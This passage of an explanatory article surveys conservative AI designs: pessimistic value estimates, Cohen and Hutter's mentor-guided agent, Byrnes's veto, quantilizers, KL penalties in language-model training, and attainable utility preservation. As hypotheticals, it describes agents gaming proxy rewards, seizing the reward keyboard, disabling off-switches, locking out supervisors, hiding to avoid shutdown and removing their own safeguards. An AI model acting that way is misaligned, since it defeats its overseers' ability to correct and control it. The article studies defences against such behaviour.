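μ(â) ≥ μ̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ μ̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

The first step holds because the estimate for â is at most Γ(â) too high, the second because the agent preferred â, and the third because the estimate for a* is at most Γ(a*) too low. The agent therefore loses at most twice the margin on the best action, however many bad actions have only one record. This limit is 0.4 in the table. If the best action had been tried only once, the limit would be 4 and the guarantee would be nearly useless. The guarantee requires the margins to hold for all the actions at once, which happens about 83% of the time with four actions and margins of two standard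 deviations.

Jin and colleagues extend the argument to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, subtracts a margin from the estimated value of each action in each situation, and picks the action with the highest result. The loss is at most twice the sum of the margins that the best policy would meet on its own path. For a class of problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they prove that no method can do much better: their result matches the theoretical limit up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps. If the records cover the best policy's path well, four times as many records roughly halve the bound on the loss. (Agents that can experiment often use the same margin with the opposite sign, as a bonus for trying things they know little about.)

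Averaging could correct the same bias if the agent started with a sound prior. An agent that knew most actions were worth about 0.2 would treat a single result of 1.40 as mostly luck. Subtracting a margin is more attractive when nobody knows whether the prior is sound, because the derivation assumes only a limit on the size of the errors. It is also attractive when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Passing up a good plan loses only the benefit it would have added, but people may be unable to reverse a bad one.

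An important assumption here for Goodhart effects is that the recorded rewards differ from the true reward only by noise. If the records consistently give heroin a score of 90, as the happiness maximiser's proxy did, more records will shrink the margin and leave heroin ranked first. To guard against a proxy that is consistently wrong, the agent has to be pessimistic about what the reward means as well as about its estimates. Some designers approximate this by training several reward models and using a low score from the group.

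### Making a sixth burrito

Teaching by example raises the same problem, since a few examples fit many concepts. In Arbital's burrito problem, the designers show an AI system five burritos and five other things. They want a safe sixth burrito, which will not match any of the first five molecule for molecule.

The simplest concept that fits the approved cases may include poisons, but the narrowest is useless because it allows nothing new. In Arbital's number puzzle, where 3, 5, 13 and 19 are approved, the narrowest rule is "only 3, 5, 13 and 19". Taylor and colleagues (2016) make the same point with 10,000 scans of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other objects. The simplest concept may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. The narrowest includes only the 10,000 originals, which the system cannot copy to the precision of the scans, so it reports that it cannot make a screwdriver.

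One definition they suggest for the middle ground is the set of unambiguously positive cases. This turns a conservative concept into a worst-case rule, because a case qualifies only if every plausible concept includes it. In the number puzzle, the plausible concepts might be "all odd numbers", "all odd numbers between 3 and 19" and "all prime numbers between 3 and 19".

| New number | Odd | Odd, 3 to 19 | Prime, 3 to 19 | Unambiguous? |
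|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 21 | Yes | No | No | No |

The system may then use 7, 11 and 17 as new examples. If the bare list "3, 5, 13 and 19" also counts as a plausible concept, there are no new examples left. The preference for simple rules is therefore essential because it excludes the bare list. Taylor and colleagues are unsure what makes a conservative concept reasonable, or whether the intuitive idea of one corresponds to anything precise.

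Training an ordinary classifier and having the system make whatever the classifier is most confident about isn't enough. The classifier learns from negative examples that people happened to collect, and a system searching for the highest score proposes objects unlike any of them. Taylor and colleagues cite research on adversarial examples, inputs that fool a classifier into confident mistakes. Adding such cases to the training data, correctly labelled, leaves others undiscovered. A second model could instead try to tell the new object from the approved ones, but this may demand too much for complex objects. If the system doesn't have the exact shade of paint, for example, the second model could reject every screwdriver it makes.

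A commenter under Arbital's article asked whether a conservative concept is simply a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. The reply was that every classifier is meant to do that, and the difficulty is that the training data may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about. A heavy penalty for false positives applies only to labelled mistakes, so it has no direct effect on a poison that never appeared in the data.

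Christiano (2016) preferred to keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the object most likely to be a burrito, which need not be the most burrito-like object. Yudkowsky doubted that this was the same as being conservative. If the rejected examples were stale and the approved ones fresh, a system might push freshness far beyond anything in the examples. A reading such as "a burrito must not be too fresh" would prevent this, but only if the system's distribution included it. He also worried that a system that had learned to model human judges might produce a strange object that makes people feel absolutely certain it is a burrito.

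Christiano (2016) argued that designers could mostly leave conservatism to the learning algorithm. He had no hope that a system would generalise "burrito" correctly from examples alone, so he assumed a process that could reliably judge burritos, given enough time, and a system that earned reward when the process approved its burritos. A system able to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would do well by making only those, and nobody would have to build in any caution. If the judge examined one burrito in a hundred, it could use 50 times as much computing power on each as the system that made them and still increase total computation by only half. Yudkowsky asked whether the system could seize control of the ratings, or use a poison that the judge's builders had never heard of. Christiano agreed that a judge would be hard to build if it had to be extremely powerful, though he thought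 it probably needed to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. Conservative concepts are therefore most useful where no such judge exists.

Arbital adds that the concept has to apply to the objects that cause the system's camera images, not the images, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. It also applies the idea to methods, so a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building a nanomachine that assembles burritos. In a game where human players walk, an agent that could fly would still push a box across the floor the way the players do. If the familiar methods all have serious side effects, the system could flag the unfamiliar step and ask a person to check it, though this helps only if the person can recognise a dangerous step.

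### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A conservative concept covers one task, and somebody has to choose the examples. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the worst-case rule to everything an agent does. The paper's idealised agent keeps a list of world-models. Each is a complete hypothesis about what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive, given its whole history and its next action. The agent gives each model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule.

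A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, the agent takes world-models in order from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then scores each policy by its expected reward under whichever of those models is worst for that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

| World-model | Probability | Familiar plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
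| First | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Third | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Fourth | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The new plan has the higher average score, 0.74 against about 0.57. With β at 0.8, the agent considers only the first two models and still prefers the new plan, whose worst score across them is 0.80. With β at 0.95, the agent also considers the third model, under which the new plan scores zero, so it keeps to the familiar plan.

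Because world-models also predict reward, two readings of the reward can appear on the list as separate models. Cohen and Hutter imagine an operator who types in the agent's reward. One model takes the reward to be whatever number someone enters at the keyboard, and another takes it to be how satisfied the operators are. An agent that averages over the models might gain by seizing the keyboard to test which one is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both would expect little reward from seizing it, because the second model predicts unhappy operators and a low reward. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal motivation and say that such reassuring arguments need more rigour than worrying ones.

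An agent that distrusts novelty learns slowly, so it has a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and works out how much reward the mentor would earn if both were correct. The mentor chooses the action if that figure exceeds the agent's highest worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case value is zero.

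With probability 1, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would in the long run, and the probability that it hands over control falls towards zero. The first result holds because a false model can stay among the most probable ones only if it comes to predict correctly what happens under the agent's actual behaviour. The agent's worst-case estimate therefore approaches the true value of what it is doing. And as long as the mentor might do much better, the agent keeps handing over control often enough to learn how.

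The results assume that the true world is on the agent's list, that the mentor's policy is on its list of mentor models, and that the rewards the agent receives always stay above some fixed positive amount. The last condition ensures that the agent meets a worst-case value of zero only finitely many times. The results hold in the limit of unlimited time and don't bound how long the agent takes to catch up.

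### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Choose any event E, such as a particular kind of catastrophe, and let μ_E be a world-model that matches the true world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If w(μ_E) is the prior probability of that model, then

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

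Until E happens, μ_E and the true model make identical predictions, so each observation changes their probabilities by the same factor. If β is close enough to 1, the set of models the agent considers will include μ_E. Any plan that triggers E then has a worst-case value of zero. If another plan has a worst case above zero, the agent prefers that one, and if none does, the mentor decides. The remaining risk is that misleading observations remove both the true model and μ_E from the set. The chance that the true model's probability ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most one in a hundred.

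This addresses the nearest unblocked strategy problem without a list of prohibitions. The happiness maximiser's programmers had to penalise each drug or machine, but for a sufficiently pessimistic agent the first use of any of them is an unprecedented event, which the designers don't have to foresee or even be able to describe. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with high probability, causing such an event has no value to the agent as a step towards more reward. If it takes little computation to determine which actions the mentor would never take, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take them either.

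Under this formula, if μ_E starts with a probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a pessimism level β of at least 0.99999999. A prior that favours simple models gives less weight to μ_E as E becomes more complicated, so preventing an intricate catastrophe requires a higher β than preventing a simple one. Cohen and Hutter point out that designers can raise the starting probabilities by first letting the mentor act alone for a long time.

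The agent's list must include μ_E for every event E that matters, so Cohen and Hutter assume that it contains every world-model a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory. The true world-model must fit within those limits, and detecting E must take little enough computation that the model still fits with the test added. They offer no practical way to run such an agent unless its list of models is very simple, though they hope approximations will keep some of its properties.

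The guarantee depends on whether an event is unprecedented, not on whether it is harmful. Once an event has occurred, the guarantee no longer covers it, even if the mentor caused it for a good reason. It may still cover a narrower event, such as giving morphine to a healthy person when the mentor has only given it to a patient in pain. The guarantee also applies to new events that are harmless or beneficial, so a very pessimistic agent may pass up many useful actions.

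The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1 point, and tails, which earns half a point. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the same would happen with a human mentor. A 99% pessimistic agent should act on patterns when its observations make it 99% certain of them, and they suspect that people very often fail to notice or exploit such patterns.

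### A veto for each part of a plan

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, applies the worst-case rule within a single plan. In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, he imagines a human assistant, Ahmed, who sometimes feels confused or torn about what to do. Byrnes would want Ahmed to do only what seems clearly good in every respect, or to stop and ask. He proposes building the same habit into an AI whose learning resembles the brain's.

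On Byrnes's account, such a system assembles each thought from smaller pieces. The thought of putting on a sock combines hand movements, a model of how socks stretch, the memory of a drawer and the prospect of a warmer foot. The exact combination is always new, so the system cannot have learned how rewarding it is. It has a separate reward prediction for each piece and needs some rule for combining these predictions. Byrnes describes a continuum of rules from the maximum through the mean to the minimum. Suppose one plan has parts valued at 9, 8 and −6, and a duller plan has parts valued at 2, 1 and 1.

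| Plan | Maximum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts valued 9, 8 and −6 | **9** | **3.67** | −6 |
| Parts valued 2, 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.33 | **1** |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that ranks plans by their mean score lets two attractive parts outweigh the bad one, whereas a system that uses the minimum rejects the plan because of the bad part and chooses the duller plan. Byrnes's example of a plan that should be rejected this way is filling the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. It would probably score very well on some of the system's values and very badly on others. If no plan is acceptable, the system does nothing, which the designers have made acceptable by default.

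Byrnes also suggests detectors for conflict and confusion in the system's thinking. Conflict occurs when one part of a plan has a very high reward prediction and another part has a very negative one, as in the trolley problem, where saving several lives requires an action that kills someone. Confusion occurs when two models that have both made many correct predictions contradict each other about the same situation. It can be a sign of the model splintering that Armstrong describes, or just an ordinary misunderstanding about, for example, protein chemistry. Byrnes is not sure what should happen after a detection. One possibility is to pause the system only if the confusion involves something critical to safety, such as its idea of its own programming or of corrections from its supervisor.

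The minimum rule works without a conflict detector. With a detector, people could pause the system when a conflict arises, suppress one side, see what thought results, then rewind and do the same with the other side. They would then strengthen whichever side they preferred. This requires tools that can read the system's thoughts well enough to compare the two results, which should be harder than detecting the conflict.

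Byrnes's veto depends on what the system has already learned to evaluate as bad. Cohen and Hutter's agent, by contrast, allows for the possibility that a new event ends all reward, even if it has no experience of anything similar. Byrnes's system starts with values and habits broadly like those of a helpful person, though he leaves open how it gets them, and a plan passes if none of its parts triggers a bad reaction. The veto can therefore miss a plan whose parts seem harmless separately but are harmful together. For example, bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaning products, but mixing them produces a toxic gas. A system that had favourable predictions for each, and had never learned about the mixture, would not veto a plan to combine them.

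Byrnes also suggests, in an appendix he calls speculative, that the human brain may require the parts of a thought to agree about reward, so that merely dwelling on a plan brings their values closer together. In his example, picturing Hitler being kind to his dog makes one think slightly better of Hitler or slightly worse of dog lovers. In such a system, the −6 might drift upwards as the system kept considering the plan, and the veto could disappear. Byrnes expects his proposal to work despite this but is not certain. He also acknowledges that someone has to set the veto threshold, and that a self-aware system might try to remove the mechanism unless it liked having it.

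### What designers have to supply

All four approaches replace an average with something lower, but they need different materials.

| Approach | What designers must supply | What the agent does when in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound | Records with reliable rewards, and valid error margins | Takes the action with the highest lower bound |
| Conservative concept | Approved examples, and a measure of simplicity | Stays near the examples, or asks a person to check |
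| Cohen and Hutter's agent | A set of models that includes the truth, a mentor, and a value for β | Hands over to the mentor |
| Byrnes's veto | Broadly good learned values, a threshold, and a safe default | Does nothing |

The lower confidence bound is the easiest to put into practice, because designers can set its margins by counting records, but it protects least against a wrong goal. Cohen and Hutter's agent has the broadest guarantee but needs a set of models that nobody can run in a complex world. The other two methods are in between. Designers could collect examples of good burritos, or try to train a system to dislike deceiving people, but there is no theorem for how many examples or aversions would be enough.

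Their fallbacks also differ in safety. An agent that always takes the action with the highest lower bound may have to act even when every option looks terrible. A mentor can respond to the situation if they are available in time and understand it. Inaction is safe for a system making a burrito but not for one driving a car at speed. One commenter suggested to Byrnes that a system with no acceptable plan might do better to keep its options open, gather information and talk to the people involved. Byrnes answered that designers may not yet trust a system to do that, but he agreed that freezing forever would eventually be a bad strategy for an AI, as it is for a person.

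## Staying close to behaviour already known to be safe

Cohen and Hutter's agent hands over to a mentor when it is in doubt. A simpler kind of agent uses the mentor's behaviour all the time, by starting from a trusted policy, which describes what a trusted person would do and how often. V determines only how the agent departs from that policy, within a limit the designers set.

To repair V, designers have to describe what people want in situations that nobody has seen yet. The best argument for staying close to ordinary conduct is that it already contains much of that information, and nobody has to put it into words. A decent person who wants to cheer up a landlady tells jokes or takes out the garbage, so a policy modelled on decent people gives almost no weight to any of the plans that the happiness maximiser's programmers had to patch.

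Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true utility into U = V + I, where V is the stated reward and I is everything it leaves out. A good teacher may omit something from the instructions as long as the demonstrations show it. The agent never learns I and assumes only that, on average, the demonstrators don't score badly on it. Reward uncertainty and pessimism both fail if the true reward is missing from the agent's list of candidates, a problem this agent avoids because it has no such list.

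Designers can also trust a class of actions without trusting every action in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the class to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A randomly chosen apple is very likely to be safe, but an agent that searches the whole heap for the apple that scores highest on a faulty test may pick the rotten one.

The proposals differ in how they measure departures from safe behaviour. Quantilizers cap how much more likely any action can become. KL penalties grow with the average change in the agent's action probabilities, and attainable utility preservation penalises changes in what the agent could do next.

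### A cap on the probability of every action

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes a quantilizer whose trusted policy is a human's as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. Let π₀(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a. The agent ranks the actions by expected V and keeps the best ones until their combined probability under π₀ reaches q. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to π₀. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10% of what a trusted person might do. With q = 1, it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions the person has some chance of taking.

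An action inside the top fraction has a new probability of Q(a) = π₀(a)/q, and an action outside it has none. One action, b, may straddle the edge. Suppose the actions ranked above b have a combined probability of t under π₀. They use up t/q of the quantilizer's probability, which leaves (q − t)/q for b. Because b reaches the edge, q − t is at most π₀(b), so b's share is at most π₀(b)/q. For every action, therefore,

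Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. Now let C(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

E_Q[C] ≤ E_π₀[C] / q

If C is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, the expected value of C is the probability of the accident. If a trusted person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. The designers don't need to know what C is, so the bound covers harms they haven't thought of.

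Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected V under the same protection. If no cost of any kind may grow by more than a factor of 1/q, every action's probability must stay at or below π₀(a)/q, because the whole cost might fall on that one action. The quantilizer gets the most V under these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1. Carey's essay *When to use quantilization* explains that varying q traces out all the efficient trade-offs between V and the guaranteed limit on hidden costs.

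### Choosing q

Suppose I is never positive, so V can overstate an action's value but not understate it. Suppose also that V overstates the value of the trusted policy's actions by at most k on average. The quantilizer's average true utility is then at least its average V minus k/q. In the invented example below, V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the trusted policy's actions, and k is 0.005.

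| q | Average V | Largest expected hidden cost (k/q) | Guaranteed average U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | **0.900** |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5.000 | −4.0005 |

The guarantee here equals 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest when q is √(2k), or 0.1. Lowering q further gains little V and multiplies the possible harm. However, the average V, which designers can observe, keeps improving all the way down the table. *Embedded Agency* calls quantilization risky because designers can keep lowering q, which seems to improve performance, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. Choosing q well requires an estimate of k, and the paper raises the question of where that estimate would come from.

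The guarantee is also weak when ordinary behaviour does a lot of harm. Taylor worried that everyday human actions might have very large effects, good and bad, through long chains of consequences. Suppose a trusted person chooses equally often between two actions whose hidden values are +1,000,000 and −1,000,000, which average to zero. If V rates the bad action slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes it every time. The expected harm doubles from 500,000 to 1,000,000, which the bound allows, but the good action is no longer taken to offset it.

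Carey worked out which assumptions about I rule this out. If I has an upper limit, so that V cannot badly understate an action's value, quantilization gives the best guarantee. If I has only a lower limit, the best guarantee comes from pure imitation or from pure optimisation. If I has neither, only exact imitation has any guarantee. The theorems also show that if an agent takes even one action outside the trusted policy's repertoire, that action could do any amount of hidden harm, because the demonstrations provide no evidence about it.

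### Quantilizers in three simulated games

Carey tested the idea by giving agents a misleading proxy reward in games where the true reward was known. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line quickly, but Carey rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to keep moving, but Carey rewarded it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table.

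The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human games that scored best on the proxy. Carey compared the quantilizers with an agent that imitated all the human games and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy. The maximisers all exploited their proxies; the one in Hopper, for example, leaned forward and fell over. In all three games, the quantilizers did better than the maximisers on the true score.

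Quantilizers were less successful against plain imitation. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse. The theorem's guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, because the penalty for trapping the ball could only lower the score. One likely difficulty is a lack of data. Carey had 3,835 human attempts at Hopper but only 380 games of pinball, and the best 1% of 380 games is about four. The theorems assume the agent can sample from the trusted policy itself, whereas a real system has to learn an approximation from limited examples.

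### Where the trusted policy comes from

When q is not too small, an agent can easily get nearly the same effect by drawing N actions from the trusted policy and taking the one with the highest V. It can only take an action it has drawn, so no action becomes more than N times as likely as under the trusted policy. With N = 100, the cap is the same as for q = 0.01. Reaching q = 0.000001 this way would take a million draws per decision, so a stronger agent would have to search for good actions, and it is less obvious how to keep a search within the caps. A reply to a reader of the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. *Quantilization*, an index of posts on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that anyone could build.

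Another difficulty is that a very accurate model of one person might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving nothing to choose among. A less accurate model offers more variety, but the extra actions come from the model's errors and may not resemble anything a person would do. One possible solution is to model what the person might have happened to think of, since people often miss a good action only because they didn't think of it.

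A quantilizer may not stay a quantilizer. Designers have long worried that an agent that settles for "good enough" might build a maximiser, since that is a very effective way to get a good result. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will probably avoid this if handing decisions to a maximiser would be bizarre under the trusted policy. *Embedded Agency*, however, points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own decision rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. These positions are compatible because the cap makes such a step unlikely if trusted people almost never take it, but offers little protection if the trusted policy comes from AI researchers, who build optimisers as part of their job.

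Later work has adapted the rule to other settings. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies it to agents whose observed reward may be false in some situations. The agent chooses at random among situations with an observed reward above a threshold, and the paper leaves open how it could adjust the threshold as it learns. In 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, restated the definition for actions that vary continuously. The team also points out in its *AISC team report* that if actions have very many dimensions, nearly all of the top fraction q can lie close to its lower edge, so a quantilizer would almost always choose an action that only just qualifies. If V's errors grow faster than Taylor's assumptions allow as the agent moves away from ordinary behaviour, it can be best to discard the very highest-scoring actions.

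### What happens over many steps

Everything so far concerns one decision. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of T steps, each action can become up to 1/q times as likely as under the trusted policy. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so a sequence can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely. With q = 0.1, six steps are enough for the bound to allow a one-in-a-million sequence to become certain.

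Taylor illustrates this with a simple game in which the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The agent plays twice, the trusted policy picks each number uniformly at random, and q is one-eighth. An agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. The trusted policy would do this once in 64 attempts on average, so any harm that occurs only for such pairs becomes 64 times as likely. An agent that quantilizes the two games together chooses among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which makes any harm at most eight times as likely as under the trusted policy.

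Designers can therefore restore the bound by having the agent choose a complete plan once, from the top fraction q of the plans a trusted person might follow. This greatly reduces what the agent can achieve. If q is 0.01, the agent can be at most 100 times more likely than the trusted person to follow any given plan. For a plan with 100 steps, each step can then be only about 5% more likely on average, since 1.047^100 is about 100.

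The separate rule is safer if the total cost is the sum of the steps' costs and each step's cost doesn't depend on the others. Each step's expected cost is then at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted policy, and so is the total. But costs don't always add up this way. In another of Taylor's examples, an AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and the trusted policy chooses by tossing a fair coin. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and runs the resulting file as a program after a million entries. Each choice is ordinary and at most twice as likely as under the trusted policy, yet the sequence could be the code of a hostile AI. Taylor doesn't expect a quantilizer to do this by accident, but the example shows that a bound derived from adding up the costs of separate steps can miss nearly all of the danger.

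The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy developed an intermediate version in 2018. In her model, hidden harm comes from the states the agent passes through. The agent's penalty depends on the largest factor by which it visits any state more often than the trusted policy would. She proved that, for a finite world with known rules, a computer can find the best such policy in a reasonable time. The method can handle the share-trading example only if the description of a state includes the contents of the file.

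### A charge for the average change

Instead of capping each action, designers can let the agent depart as far as it likes and charge it for the distance. If π is the agent's policy, the KL divergence from the trusted policy is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

This is zero when the two policies are identical, grows as the agent favours actions that the trusted policy rarely takes, and is infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the trusted policy never would. The agent maximises

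E_π[V] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is now the price of departure. To find the best policy, define

π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(V(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) exp(V(a)/β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives V(a) = β log(π\*(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this for V in the objective, and combining the logarithms, leaves

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

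The agent's choice of π does not affect β log Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two policies are the same, so the best choice is π = π\*. This policy reweights the trusted policy's probabilities by exp(V/β). Each time the gap in V between two actions widens by β, the odds in favour of the better one multiply by about 2.7. A large β keeps the agent close to the trusted policy, and a β near zero turns it into a maximiser. Marklund and colleagues use the same formula in their model of optimisation pressure, with λ equal to 1/β.

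Suppose the scores are again 90 for heroin, 88 for cocaine and 5 for jokes, and that a trusted person would choose each drug one time in a million and otherwise tell jokes. The last column shows what happens after a patch lowers heroin's score to −10.

| Agent | Chance of heroin or cocaine | Chance of cocaine after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 20 | 0.013% | 0.006% |
| KL penalty, β = 10 | 0.89% | 0.40% |
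| KL penalty, β = 5 | 97.6% | 94.2% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Maximiser | 100% | 100% |

With β = 20 the agent is about as safe as the quantilizer, but with β = 5 it is almost certain to choose a drug. The quantilizer's figures don't depend on how high the drugs score, because it can make an action at most 100 times as likely, whether heroin scores 90 or 9 million. A KL penalty has no fixed cap. The more an action's V exceeds that of ordinary actions, the more its probability can grow, so the protection is weakest where V is most exaggerated, as can happen with heavy-tailed errors.

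### KL penalties in language models

The KL penalty became a standard part of training language models on human feedback. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers and keep a frozen copy of it as π₀. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the reward model's score, V, while the penalty keeps it near the frozen copy. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way in 2022.

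The penalty suits this task because the reward model has learned only from answers that people compared, and most of those came from models much like π₀. A language model that moves far from π₀ can find text that scores highly for no good reason. The penalty is also easy to calculate, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the logarithm of the probability of a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. The training program can therefore penalise each token for its own part of the departure. These penalties add up across the answer, so a long series of small departures can be penalised as much as one large one, unlike with a quantilizer that gets a fresh allowance at each step.

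Some developers use the formula in reverse. Since V(a) = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z, any policy implies a reward for which it would be the best choice. When people compare two answers to the same prompt, the Z term is the same for both, so it cancels. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, uses this to fit a language model to people's choices without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The trusted policy stays in the formula, and β has the same meaning.

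By 2025, penalties of this type remained common where V was a learned model of human preferences, but several published training methods had dropped them where a program could check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. One of these methods, DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Companies publish few such details about their leading models, so outsiders can't say how many are still trained with a penalty. Many developers also limit how far the model can move from its latest version in a single training update, which makes training more stable but doesn't restrict how far the model ends up from π₀.

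### A charge for changing what is possible

Quantilizers and KL penalties need a trusted policy. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) instead measure departures from doing nothing. They see reward design as a repeated game in which designers state a reward, watch the agent, and correct the reward when something goes wrong. A mistake is tolerable if the correction can still do some good, but a better reward comes too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment.

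An agent in this game should preserve its ability to pursue whatever reward the designers give it next. Nobody knows what that will be, so attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses a set of other rewards as stand-ins. For each auxiliary reward i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total the agent could still collect if it took action a in state s and then did as well as possible by that reward. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. In place of V, the agent maximises

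V(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's prospects under each auxiliary reward. The denominator is the total of those prospects if the agent does nothing, so the penalty doesn't depend on the rewards' units. In the invented example below, there are two auxiliary rewards and λ is 0.67.

| Action | V | Q₁ | Q₂ | Penalty before λ | Total |
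|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Push a crate into a corner to take a short cut | 1.0 | 4 | 9 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Walk around the crate | 0.9 | 10 | 9.8 | 0.01 | **0.89** |
| Lock the supervisor out of the control room | 1.1 | 16 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

AUP penalises an agent for locking out its supervisor, even though doing so increases the agent's prospects. Turner and colleagues chose to penalise gains as well as losses because people must remain able to correct the agent. If only losses counted, an agent about to be switched off could hide in the factory without penalty, since staying active would improve its prospects under nearly every reward.

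### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each with one tempting side effect. In Options, the agent can push a crate irreversibly into a corner on its way to a goal. In Damage, it can bump into a pacing person. In Correction, it can disable its own off-switch. In Offset, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and should not put the vase back afterwards. In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should leave the pallet alone.

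The auxiliary set contained 30 randomly generated reward functions. The experimenters compared AUP with several variants and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, without planning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
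| AUP, penalising only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

None of the random rewards was defined in terms of crates or people, yet as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. If preserving one goal were unrelated to preserving another, the agent would have needed an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". But wedging a crate into a corner rules out many possible futures at once, so the loss will usually show up in even a few arbitrary goals. AUP's advantage over relative reachability seems to come from details of the design. Turner and colleagues expected relative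 reachability to pass all five tests if it adopted AUP's comparison with inaction and penalty for gains.

The choice of λ also matters. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent's prospects under every auxiliary reward fell to zero. The penalty was then 1 before being multiplied by λ, which made the total reward for success 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this total was negative and the agent never went to the goal. The experimenters suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which worked in worlds where they could watch each attempt. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust λ during use, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after a safe one.

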